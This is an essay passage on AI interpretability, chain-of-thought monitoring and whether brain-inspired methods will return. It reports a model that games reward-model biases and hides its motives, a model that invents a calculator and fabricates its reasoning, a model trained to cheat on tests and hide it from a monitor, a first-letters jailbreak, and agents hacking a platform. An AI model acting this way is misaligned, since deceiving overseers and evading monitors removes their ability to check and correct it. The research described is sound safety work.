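where P(o|a) is the probability of each outcome if it takes that action. A 60% chance of an outcome worth 10, with nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 6, so the program would prefer it to a certain 5. If the machine did something unwelcome, its programmers could look separately for a mistake in the values, the probabilities or the search for actions.

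A stated goal also gives mathematicians something to prove theorems about. One of the draft's examples of transparent AI was the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. It would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change served its goal. That safeguard appealed to people who feared that an AI might lose its original goals as it improved itself.

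However, nobody had built a transparent AI with general abilities. Nobody knew how to write human values as a formula either, and a proof that a machine pursues a goal gives little reassurance if the goal is wrong. So the success of training took away a method that people had hoped for but did not yet have.

### What developers choose and what they get

Developers choose a language model's architecture, data and measure of error, but these choices do not fully determine what it learns. If the only training example turns 2 into 4, then doubling, squaring and adding 2 all fit it, but they turn 3 into 6, 9 and 5. Real training uses vastly more examples, which rule out most alternatives but not all.

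*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which this gap mattered. Researchers gave a model fictional documents about the biases of reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, for example, and to poems that ended with a verse about the poem. The researchers then trained the model to satisfy some of these biases. It began to satisfy others that it hadn't been trained to satisfy, including the one about poems. It had learned a general strategy of seeking high scores from reward models. The researchers had also penalised it for mentioning the biases, and it concealed its motives when they asked.

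### Tracing a model's steps

Interpretability research tries to find out what goes on inside a trained neural network. It is in effect reverse-engineering, applied to an artificial network instead of the brain. Lindsey and colleagues compare their work to biology. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

A single unit in such a model is hard to interpret because it usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. The team got round this with a method that a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, sets out:

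1. **Build a more readable substitute.** They trained a second network to imitate most of the model's units using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. They labelled each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so one might stand for Texas.
2. **Fit it to one prompt.** They copied the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, and added corrections for whatever the substitute got wrong.
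3. **Draw a graph.** They traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer, removed the unimportant ones and grouped related ones by hand.
4. **Test the graph on the original model.** They suppressed or replaced groups of features and checked whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. A direct link from Dallas to Austin also contributed. Replacing the Texas features with those for California made the model answer "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that it used the intermediate step rather than only a memorised pairing of Dallas with Austin.

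Other prompts revealed methods that nobody had designed. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated that the sum was near 92 and separately worked out that it ended in 5, then combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a different process. A developer therefore can't find out how a model works just by asking it.

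The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published came from these successes. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. An experienced user needs an hour or two to understand the graph for one prompt, and more time to run the tests. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the model moved information where it did.

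The team also applied the method to the model with the hidden goal. A feature for reward-model biases was active in all 100 test conversations, but in only one of 100 when they removed the formatting that marked the text as a conversation. Suppressing this and related features cut the chance that the model would add an extra verse after a poem from about 48% to 12%. The result is impressive, although the researchers already knew which goal they were looking for.

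### Evidence against the tools

The substitute network in circuit tracing is closely related to the sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a small number of active features. Many interpretability researchers had put a lot of work into them. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting users who wanted help with something harmful.

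They compared detectors built from autoencoder features with a linear probe, which multiplies a model's internal numbers by a set of weights, adds them up and gives a yes or no. They trained both kinds of detector on some tricks for disguising harmful requests and tested them on others. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar tricks. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature could not learn the training examples. One that used about 20 features learned them but did distinctly worse on the new tricks. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

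The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they still found them useful for exploring data. The features had revealed, for example, that punctuation indicated which requests in their collection were harmful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched the results of several such uses with simpler methods.

Smith and colleagues acknowledged that the model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder could be working properly. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

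Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording had applied the same kind of check to neuroscience in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They used standard methods of brain research on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that has 3,510 transistors and that engineers understand completely. They had a perfect wiring map and could record every transistor while the chip ran one of three video games, including Donkey Kong.

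The methods found patterns but did not reveal how the chip works. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. The researchers also removed each transistor in turn, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. In 1,565 cases nothing happened, and in 1,560 every game failed. Some of the remaining transistors were necessary for only one game, because they perform simple operations, such as addition, that the game happens to need at a particular point. A careless scientist might conclude that one of these transistors is dedicated to Donkey Kong.

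This result counts against the expectation that a complete map and recording of the brain would reveal its principles. It is also a warning for interpretability, because researchers can already read every number in a language model and still don't understand it. But they can choose their inputs more freely than Jonas and Kording could, who wrote that removing transistors might have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat one operation. Lindsey and colleagues did something like this when they ran 10,000 addition problems through a model to see what each feature responded to.

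By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had largely given up on complete reverse-engineering. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), argued for partial methods that researchers can test on today's models and connect to specific safety goals. The linear probe fits this approach well because a company can use it to flag a harmful request without knowing how the model processes the request.

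### Was the loss of transparency a real loss?

Safety researchers had feared neuromorphic AI partly because its makers might not understand it, and the makers of today's leading AI systems do not fully understand them. Lindsey and colleagues call the gaps in their understanding "unacceptably large" for guaranteeing that powerful models are aligned. They also warn that their method would quite likely miss a dangerous computation.

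An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe if the audit would usually miss a dangerous goal. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that an audit would find such a goal 25% of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 16%. If the audit would find such a goal 90% of the time, the chance would fall to about 2%.

Whether building AI before understanding it is a loss depends on what would have happened otherwise. A brain emulation would have been opaque too. Readers of the 2011 drafts noticed this at once. One, commenting on the *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft*, called an emulation "a very opaque system" that people might come to understand better with time. Supporters of emulation were relying on inherited human motives, not on being able to read the software. Only transparent AI promised real understanding,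 and nobody knew whether it could reach human level.

Language models don't inherit a person's motives as a brain emulation would, but they learn human concepts. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used many of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It also had general features for harmful requests, which apparently formed when Anthropic trained it to hold conversations. Learned concepts like these ease the old problem of defining values in code, because a developer can ask for fairness in words and the model can apply the word much as people do.

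However, a concept can be present in a model without controlling what the model does. In one test, a user hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words and asked how to make one. The model spelled out the word, began to give instructions, and refused only when it reached a new sentence. Its features for bombs had not activated those for harmful requests in time. Training produced a model that represents human values in rich detail, which the makers of transparent AI would have struggled to write down, but developers still have to make sure that the model acts on those values.

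On balance, safety researchers are worse off with trained models than they would have been with a working transparent AI, but building one was never realistic on the same timescale. The comparison with brain emulation is closer, because an emulation might have been easier to trust, but a language model is much easier to experiment on. Researchers can run it millions of times and alter its internals without harming a copied person.

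### How far written reasoning can be trusted

Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps in ordinary language, which few people in 2011 expected. A person or a second program can check this record for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, called this a "new and fragile" opportunity for AI safety.

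A model's written reasoning is most useful as a record when the model cannot solve a problem without writing down its steps. Even then, the written steps may differ from the actual computation. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal computation. But when they asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't work out, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. When a user suggested an answer, the model worked backwards from the suggestion and presented the result as an ordinary calculation.

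*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions for monitoring a model's reasoning. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, people must be able to read that reasoning, and it must reflect the actual computation. The monitor must also notice harmful behaviour, and reading the reasoning must reveal more than watching the model's actions would.

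In 2026, models began to need written reasoning less. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, showed "a substantial decrease" in how well its reasoning could be monitored, and that it could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models but still legible, and Anthropic raised concerns about its most powerful models. According to press reports, which OpenAI has not fully confirmed, Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes anything.

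Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the chief scientist had also co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report on this interpretability. OpenAI reported the decline in interpretability but released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve readable reasoning.

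As of late 2026, developers can still use a model's written reasoning to catch some misbehaviour. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, OpenAI said that monitoring the agents' reasoning would probably have caught them if it had been switched on. But developers should not treat harmless-looking reasoning as proof of safety, especially on tasks a model can do without writing anything down. They can also make the reasoning less reliable by penalising suspicious statements in training, because the model may learn to leave out the statements and keep the behaviour.

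Some of the damage may be repairable. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that carries information about the answer. The model writes several pieces of reasoning for one question, each with an answer, and the training program compares each answer's probability after its own reasoning with its average probability across all of them. If an answer has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 20% after each of three others, the average is 35%, and the reward for a one-token answer is ln(0.80/0.35), or about 0.83. If the reasoning makes no difference to the answer, the reward is zero. A separate penalty discourages the model from developing a private code.

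Anwar and colleagues tried this on a small model that they had trained to cheat on programming tests and hide the cheating from a monitor. Before the extra training, the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating solutions. Afterwards it caught 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The monitor still missed more than six in ten of the cheating solutions, and the models they worked with were far less capable than Astra.

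## Learning from less data and learning on the job: will the brain route return?

Language models got a long way without a theory of the brain, but they learn very differently from people. They need enormous amounts of text, and their connection strengths normally stay fixed once developers release them. Some researchers think brain science will have to supply what is missing. Their argument has four premises:

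1. People learn from far less data than AI models do. In other words, people have better sample efficiency.
2. People go on learning lasting new things throughout life without losing the old ones, an ability that researchers call continual learning.
3. AI cannot become fully general without these two abilities.
4. Studying the brain is the best way to get them.

The first two premises are well supported. The third is harder to judge because AI has kept improving while both gaps stayed open. Little evidence so far supports the fourth.

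### Words heard and tokens read

Children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, according to Frank's *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026). That comes to at most 30 or 40 million words by age three. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports published estimates of 6 to 60 million words for the first five years.

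Developers of the leading models rarely say how much text they use, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, a recent language model, was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. About 13.7 trillion of these are unique, so the model was trained on each one 1.7 times on average. Beam's total is 17 times that of Chinchilla, an earlier language model. The organizers of BabyLM, a research competition on learning from little text, calculate that Chinchilla was itself trained on well over 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard.

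The comparison is a little unfair to the models. More than a third of Beam's training text is computer code and nearly a quarter is science and mathematics, and no 13-year-old knows all that. A fairer test uses something both children and models have to learn, such as vocabulary or grammar.

Frank chose vocabulary and analysed reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. He fitted an equation in which the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to t^κ, where t is the child's age. If every word heard counted equally, κ would be 1 and doubling the age would double the odds. His estimates for children lie between 10.6 and 13.3. With κ at 11, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 2,000, so a child with a 1-in-1,000 chance of saying a word at 12 months has a two-in-three chance of saying it at 24 months.

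Small language models trained on up to 24 million words from conversations with children had a κ of around 1. Children therefore seem to get better at learning as they go, while the models get the steady returns that scaling laws describe. Some of the children's acceleration may come from getting better at speaking, since parents reported the words their children said. Frank suggests two other causes, which his data can't separate: memory and processing speed improve with age, and children use the words they know to work out new ones.

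### The BabyLM Challenge

Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has tested whether language models can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants may train on up to 100 million words in the Strict track and up to 10 million in Strict-Small. The organisers supply speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles, simple encyclopedia articles and conversations, but entrants may use their own text instead. Since 2025, the rules have limited models to about ten passes through their training text.

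One of the main tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The best model in the review *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score about 90%.

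That is close, but the models do much worse on rarer constructions. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on up to 50 million words barely beat chance on how English forms questions, and that more text hardly helped. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky argue that children learn this because they are born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Bazin and colleagues conclude that their results neither refute nor prove that argument.

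The best results in the 2025 BabyLM Challenge came from changes to the network or the training objective, according to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). The winner on language tasks in the Strict-Small track hid words from the model and concentrated on those that were hardest for it to predict. Its training text contained no speech to children, although many entrants have tried to imitate childhood. The most popular method in 2025 was curriculum learning, which usually means presenting text in a planned order, such as from simple to complex.

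Progress in the Strict track had also stalled. The 2025 winner on language tasks scored 58.4. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, scored 63.0 when the organisers retrained it as a baseline. It is a transformer that learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones.

Two more child-like ideas, learning from pictures alongside text and learning from a teacher's feedback, had their own tracks until the organisers merged them into the main tracks for 2026. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, explain that few people had entered, that no picture-trained model beat the baselines and that no model with a teacher beat those in the Strict track. The evidence on pictures is thin, since the 2025 track had a single entry, and Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that the image data they supplied may have held entrants back. *Dialogue Is Not Enough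 to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that neither dialogue nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development was enough to make a BabyLM communicative.

The 2026 entries continued the pattern. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes the model that led the new track for English, Dutch and Chinese when it was submitted. The model beat the official baseline by about 11 points on the public tests, and roughly nine of those came from preparing the text. The researchers joined short fragments together, had another language model shorten the result, which removed every "uh" and "you know", and then had it translate the English. This made the text less like what a child hears. The gain also doesn't come purely from sample efficiency, because the model that rewrote the text had learned from vastly more text than a child ever hears.

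*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that two models with a new way of comparing tokens ranked sixth and seventh of 55 in the Strict track. The order in which one of them learned words was not reliably related to the order in which children learn them.

So child-like methods have not won. But BabyLM tests imitations of a child's experience, and few entrants have tried to copy a child's brain. Speech to children may help only a learner equipped to use it. Bazin and colleagues take a similar view, because models trained on Wikipedia do about as well as models trained on conversations with children, which suggests that models and children carry out different computations.

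### What the word count leaves out

A common reply to the first premise, close to Zador's argument, is that evolution did much of the child's learning in advance. But the genome is small, so it can hold only a good learning procedure and some useful starting structure, both of which engineers would like to have.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave another reason to doubt the reply in a November 2025 interview with Patel. He said evolution might explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, since our ancestors needed good vision and movement for millions of years. But it doesn't explain mathematics and programming well, because they are much too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. Sutskever concluded that people probably have a better way of learning in general.

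The comparison also leaves out the senses. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, which comes to roughly 10^14 bytes in total. Beam's training text is about the same size, at about four bytes a token, so by this measure the child has no shortage of data.

Raw bytes overstate how much useful data children get from vision, though, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* belongs to a line of research that studies the question directly by training networks on recordings made from a child's point of view. *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* points to another omission, the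 language children produce themselves. Counting sensory input and children's own language makes the gap smaller than the word counts suggest, but it doesn't show that current models use their data as well as people do.

### Spending more computation on the same text

A child's brain also does much more computation for each word. The GPT-BERT baseline in the Strict track has about 120 million parameters and processed about 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats. At 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, its training took about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 13 years, over 300,000 times as much. Most of that computation is for seeing, moving and everything else a child does, but even a small fraction of it would far exceed the model's total.

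Perhaps, then, models waste data partly because their developers have had plenty of it. The Chinchilla rule is a guide to getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation. It doesn't cover how to get the most from a fixed amount of text, which becomes more important as good text runs out. Researchers found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text, and that further repeats help less and less.

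In 2025 a Stanford team led by Konwoo Kim asked how well a language model could learn from 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. They used a much stronger penalty on large connection strengths, which discourages a network from memorising its text, and averaged the predictions of several networks. They estimated that this would match ordinary training on about five times as much data. They could also train one smaller network to imitate the group and keep most of the benefit. The penalty and the averaging are both long established in machine learning, and neither came from the brain.

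A fivefold saving is small compared with a gap of 10,000-fold or more, and more computation does not guarantee a better result. Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between computation and scores in the 2025 Strict tracks. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explores looped transformers as another way to use computation. It treats BabyLM as a useful test because the rules limit training words and repeated passes over them, but not computation.

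### Why new training can erase old skills

A simple network might multiply each of two inputs by a connection strength and add the results. If both strengths are 1, inputs of 1 and 1 give 2, which is the right answer. Its developer then trains it on a second task, where inputs of 1 and 0 should give 3. Because the second input is 0, only the first connection affects the answer, so training raises its strength to 3 and leaves the other at 1. The network now gets the new task right but gives 4 on the old one.

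Strengths of 3 and −1 would have handled both tasks, so the network had enough capacity. Training didn't find that solution because the error on the new task carried no information about the old one. Researchers call the result catastrophic forgetting.

Mixing old examples with the new ones solves the problem here and often helps in real networks too. This method is harder to use for a company that wants a model to learn from every customer's work. The company would have to keep choosing enough old material to protect every existing skill, repeat its safety tests after each change, and stop one customer's secrets from reaching another.

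Developers mostly avoid the problem by leaving the model's parameters unchanged and putting more text in its context. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models designed to process a million tokens at once, about as many words as a child hears in somewhere between three weeks and seven months. A model can learn a new task from material in its context, but it loses what it learned when the context is gone. Software can also save notes in an external memory and retrieve them later, which works well for a customer's preferences or the location of a file.

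Notes are a poor substitute for skill. In a June 2025 essay, Patel compared relying on them to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending them away after the first mistake, and giving the next student written instructions. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions got.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Google's Nested Learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues presented in November 2025, treats a network as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. An ordinary language model has only two speeds, since its context changes with every token and its parameters never change after training. The team's trial model, Hope, adds speeds in between, so that parts that update often hold recent information and parts that update rarely preserve older knowledge. Like the earlier paper on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, Nested Learning compares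 its approach to the brain, which also changes on several timescales.

Hope did better than transformers and other recent designs of similar size at predicting text, answering common-sense questions and finding details in long documents. But the versions originally tested had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and good scores on such tests do not show that a model can learn a job over several months.

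A team at Meta tried a narrower approach in October 2025. Their model had a large bank of memory slots, and they updated only the few slots that the model used much more for a new fact than for ordinary text. When they taught the model new facts by adjusting all its parameters, its score on older questions fell by 89%. When they updated only the selected slots, the model learned as much and its score fell by 11%. This is progress on forgetting, though facts are easier to add than skills or judgement.

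### Do the gaps matter?

Patel regarded the lack of continual learning as the main reason models weren't replacing more office workers. He argued that people are valuable at work largely because they build up context and learn from their own failures. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish, and that by 2032 one could learn on the job as easily as a person.

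Sutskever divided the recent history of AI into an age of research until 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and said the age of research was now returning. He thought existing methods would improve somewhat further and then stall, because models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He expected a system that learns like a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

Neither man predicted an immediate halt, so the progress of 2026 doesn't refute them. But it shows how much models can do, especially in mathematics, even with both gaps still open. The models' weaker judgement in Epoch's office tasks fits Patel's complaint better. Developers still make improvements mainly by releasing new models.

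AI companies can also compensate for slow learning in a way that people can't. If a million copies of a model each work for one day, they gather more than 2,700 years of experience in total, which developers can use to train the next version. This suits tasks that many customers share, but it helps much less with a task that only one firm has, which may offer only a handful of past cases to learn from.

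Learning an unfamiliar job is cognitive work that a human-level AI would have to do, so the third premise is nearly true by definition. But AI could transform the economy, or become dangerous, well before it reached human level.

### Jeff Hawkins and the Thousand Brains Project

Hawkins has pursued brain-based AI for longer than almost anyone else in the field. In his 2004 book *On Intelligence*, he proposed that the neocortex stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what comes next. He co-founded the company Numenta in 2005 to turn such ideas into software. Prediction did become central to AI, but through networks trained on text with backpropagation rather than through his model of the cortex.

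His later theory concerns the cortical column, the small unit that Markram tried to simulate. Hawkins thinks each column learns complete models of objects by storing each sensation with its location on the object. Many columns vote on what the object is. Someone who touches a cup with one finger has to move the finger around to recognise the cup, but someone who grasps it with five fingers may recognise it at once, because five sets of columns can combine their information.

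The Thousand Brains Project, which began at Numenta and became an independent non-profit in 2025, is building open-source software based on this theory. Its first system, Monty, learns an object's shape by moving a simulated sensor over it. In tests published that year, Monty recognised 77 household objects and their orientations. It needed few examples, used far less computation than a vision transformer, and learned new objects without forgetting earlier ones.

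Monty has therefore shown both abilities that language models lack, but only in a small domain. It stores a separate model of each object, which makes forgetting easy to avoid. Nobody has shown that the method extends to language, planning or mathematics. After more than twenty years, Hawkins's programme has produced an interesting perception system, but nothing that rivals trained networks in general ability.

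### Adam Marblestone and Steven Byrnes

Adam Marblestone, who runs the science organisation Convergent Research, looks for the brain's advantage in the errors it learns to reduce. He told Patel in December 2025 that AI researchers had focused on network layouts and learning rules while using very simple measures of error, such as how well a model predicts the next token. Evolution may have given the brain many specific measures of error, which switch on at different stages of development.

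He drew on the work of Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch and a smaller part with inborn drives and reflexes. Suppose the inborn part contains a crude detector for small scuttling things, which triggers fear. The learning part learns to predict when this will happen. Eventually the words "there's a spider on your back" are enough to cause fear, although the genome contains no information about English. A few simple signals could thus steer learning about things that were absent while the brain evolved.

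This is a plausible account of how a small genome could make a child learn efficiently, but nobody has used it to build a model that learns language from as few words as a child hears. Marblestone wants much better maps of the brain to test such ideas. Convergent Research helped start E11 Bio, whose protein barcodes are a real result, but so far only in neuroscience.

Byrnes expects general AI to come from a brain-like design rather than from language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that AGI does not exist yet, and compares today's models to people who could do narrow parts of running a company but needed angels to keep the whole project on course. He also argues that a model can't acquire continual learning by imitating people who have it, because their words don't contain the process that changes their brains. Developers now also train models by trial and error, which this argument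 doesn't cover, but Byrnes doubts that will be enough either.

Byrnes studies how to make the system he predicts safe rather than trying to build it, including which inborn drives lead people to care about one another. The safety researchers of 2011 feared a brain-like AI that lacked compassion, and his work is one of the few direct attempts to find out which drives such an AI would be missing.

### New laboratories

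Investors have started to pay for research on sample efficiency. Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory that launched in January 2026 with $180 million, wants to train capable models on far less data. Its founders see the brain as proof that this is possible, but not as a design to copy. They use the brain as a benchmark for learning, much as Moravec used it as a benchmark for computing power. Sutskever's company has raised billions of dollars to look for a better way of learning, but it had not released a model when he gave his interview. Both companies raised their money on the basis of a research plan and the reputations of the people behind it.

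The fourth premise is weakest here. Even people who cite the brain as proof that better learning is possible often expect to find the method by experimenting on artificial networks. Such experiments take days and developers can repeat them thousands of times, whereas neuroscientists still can't read a learning rule from a brain. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that 3 × 10^23 FLOP, perhaps what a brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000, and expected the price to fall to around $30,000 within five years. At that price, many groups will be able to test new ideas at this scale, whether or not the ideas come from neuroscience.

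### Would a new paradigm buy time?

In his 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues against people who conclude that AGI's dangers are far off because they think language models will never reach it. He accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs an advance as big as the transformer, which arrived nine years before the essay, or modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

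He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a years has an a/(a + t) chance of lasting another t years. The chance is one half when t equals a, so the median wait is nine more years for an advance like the transformer and sixteen for one like deep learning. The chance is 75% when t is a third of a, which leaves a 25% chance of an advance like the transformer within three years and of one like deep learning within about five.

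The numbers are rough, because Lindy's law is a guess based only on how long something has lasted, and Alexander chose which past advances to count. The next big advance also might not be the one that AGI needs. But his broader point does not depend on the exact figures. Someone who is sure that AI needs a new idea still has no good reason to be sure that the idea is decades away, particularly when far more people are looking for it than in 2017.

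Alexander also expects the delay between discovery and use to be shorter than before. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers. He thinks they will stay with language models while scaling works, then try the alternatives that researchers already have. This assumes that one of those alternatives works. If progress instead requires a fact about the brain that nobody has discovered, companies will not find it by adding more chips.

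Byrnes thinks a brain-like design would make matters worse. In his view, most of the work lies in getting such a system to be useful at all, so it could go from unimpressive to superhuman with little warning. One reader commented on *Foom & Doom 1* that developers could combine the new design with language models and use much more imitation than human brains do, which would make the change more gradual. Either way, safety researchers might have to rebuild some of their methods, because a system that learns continually can change after testing.
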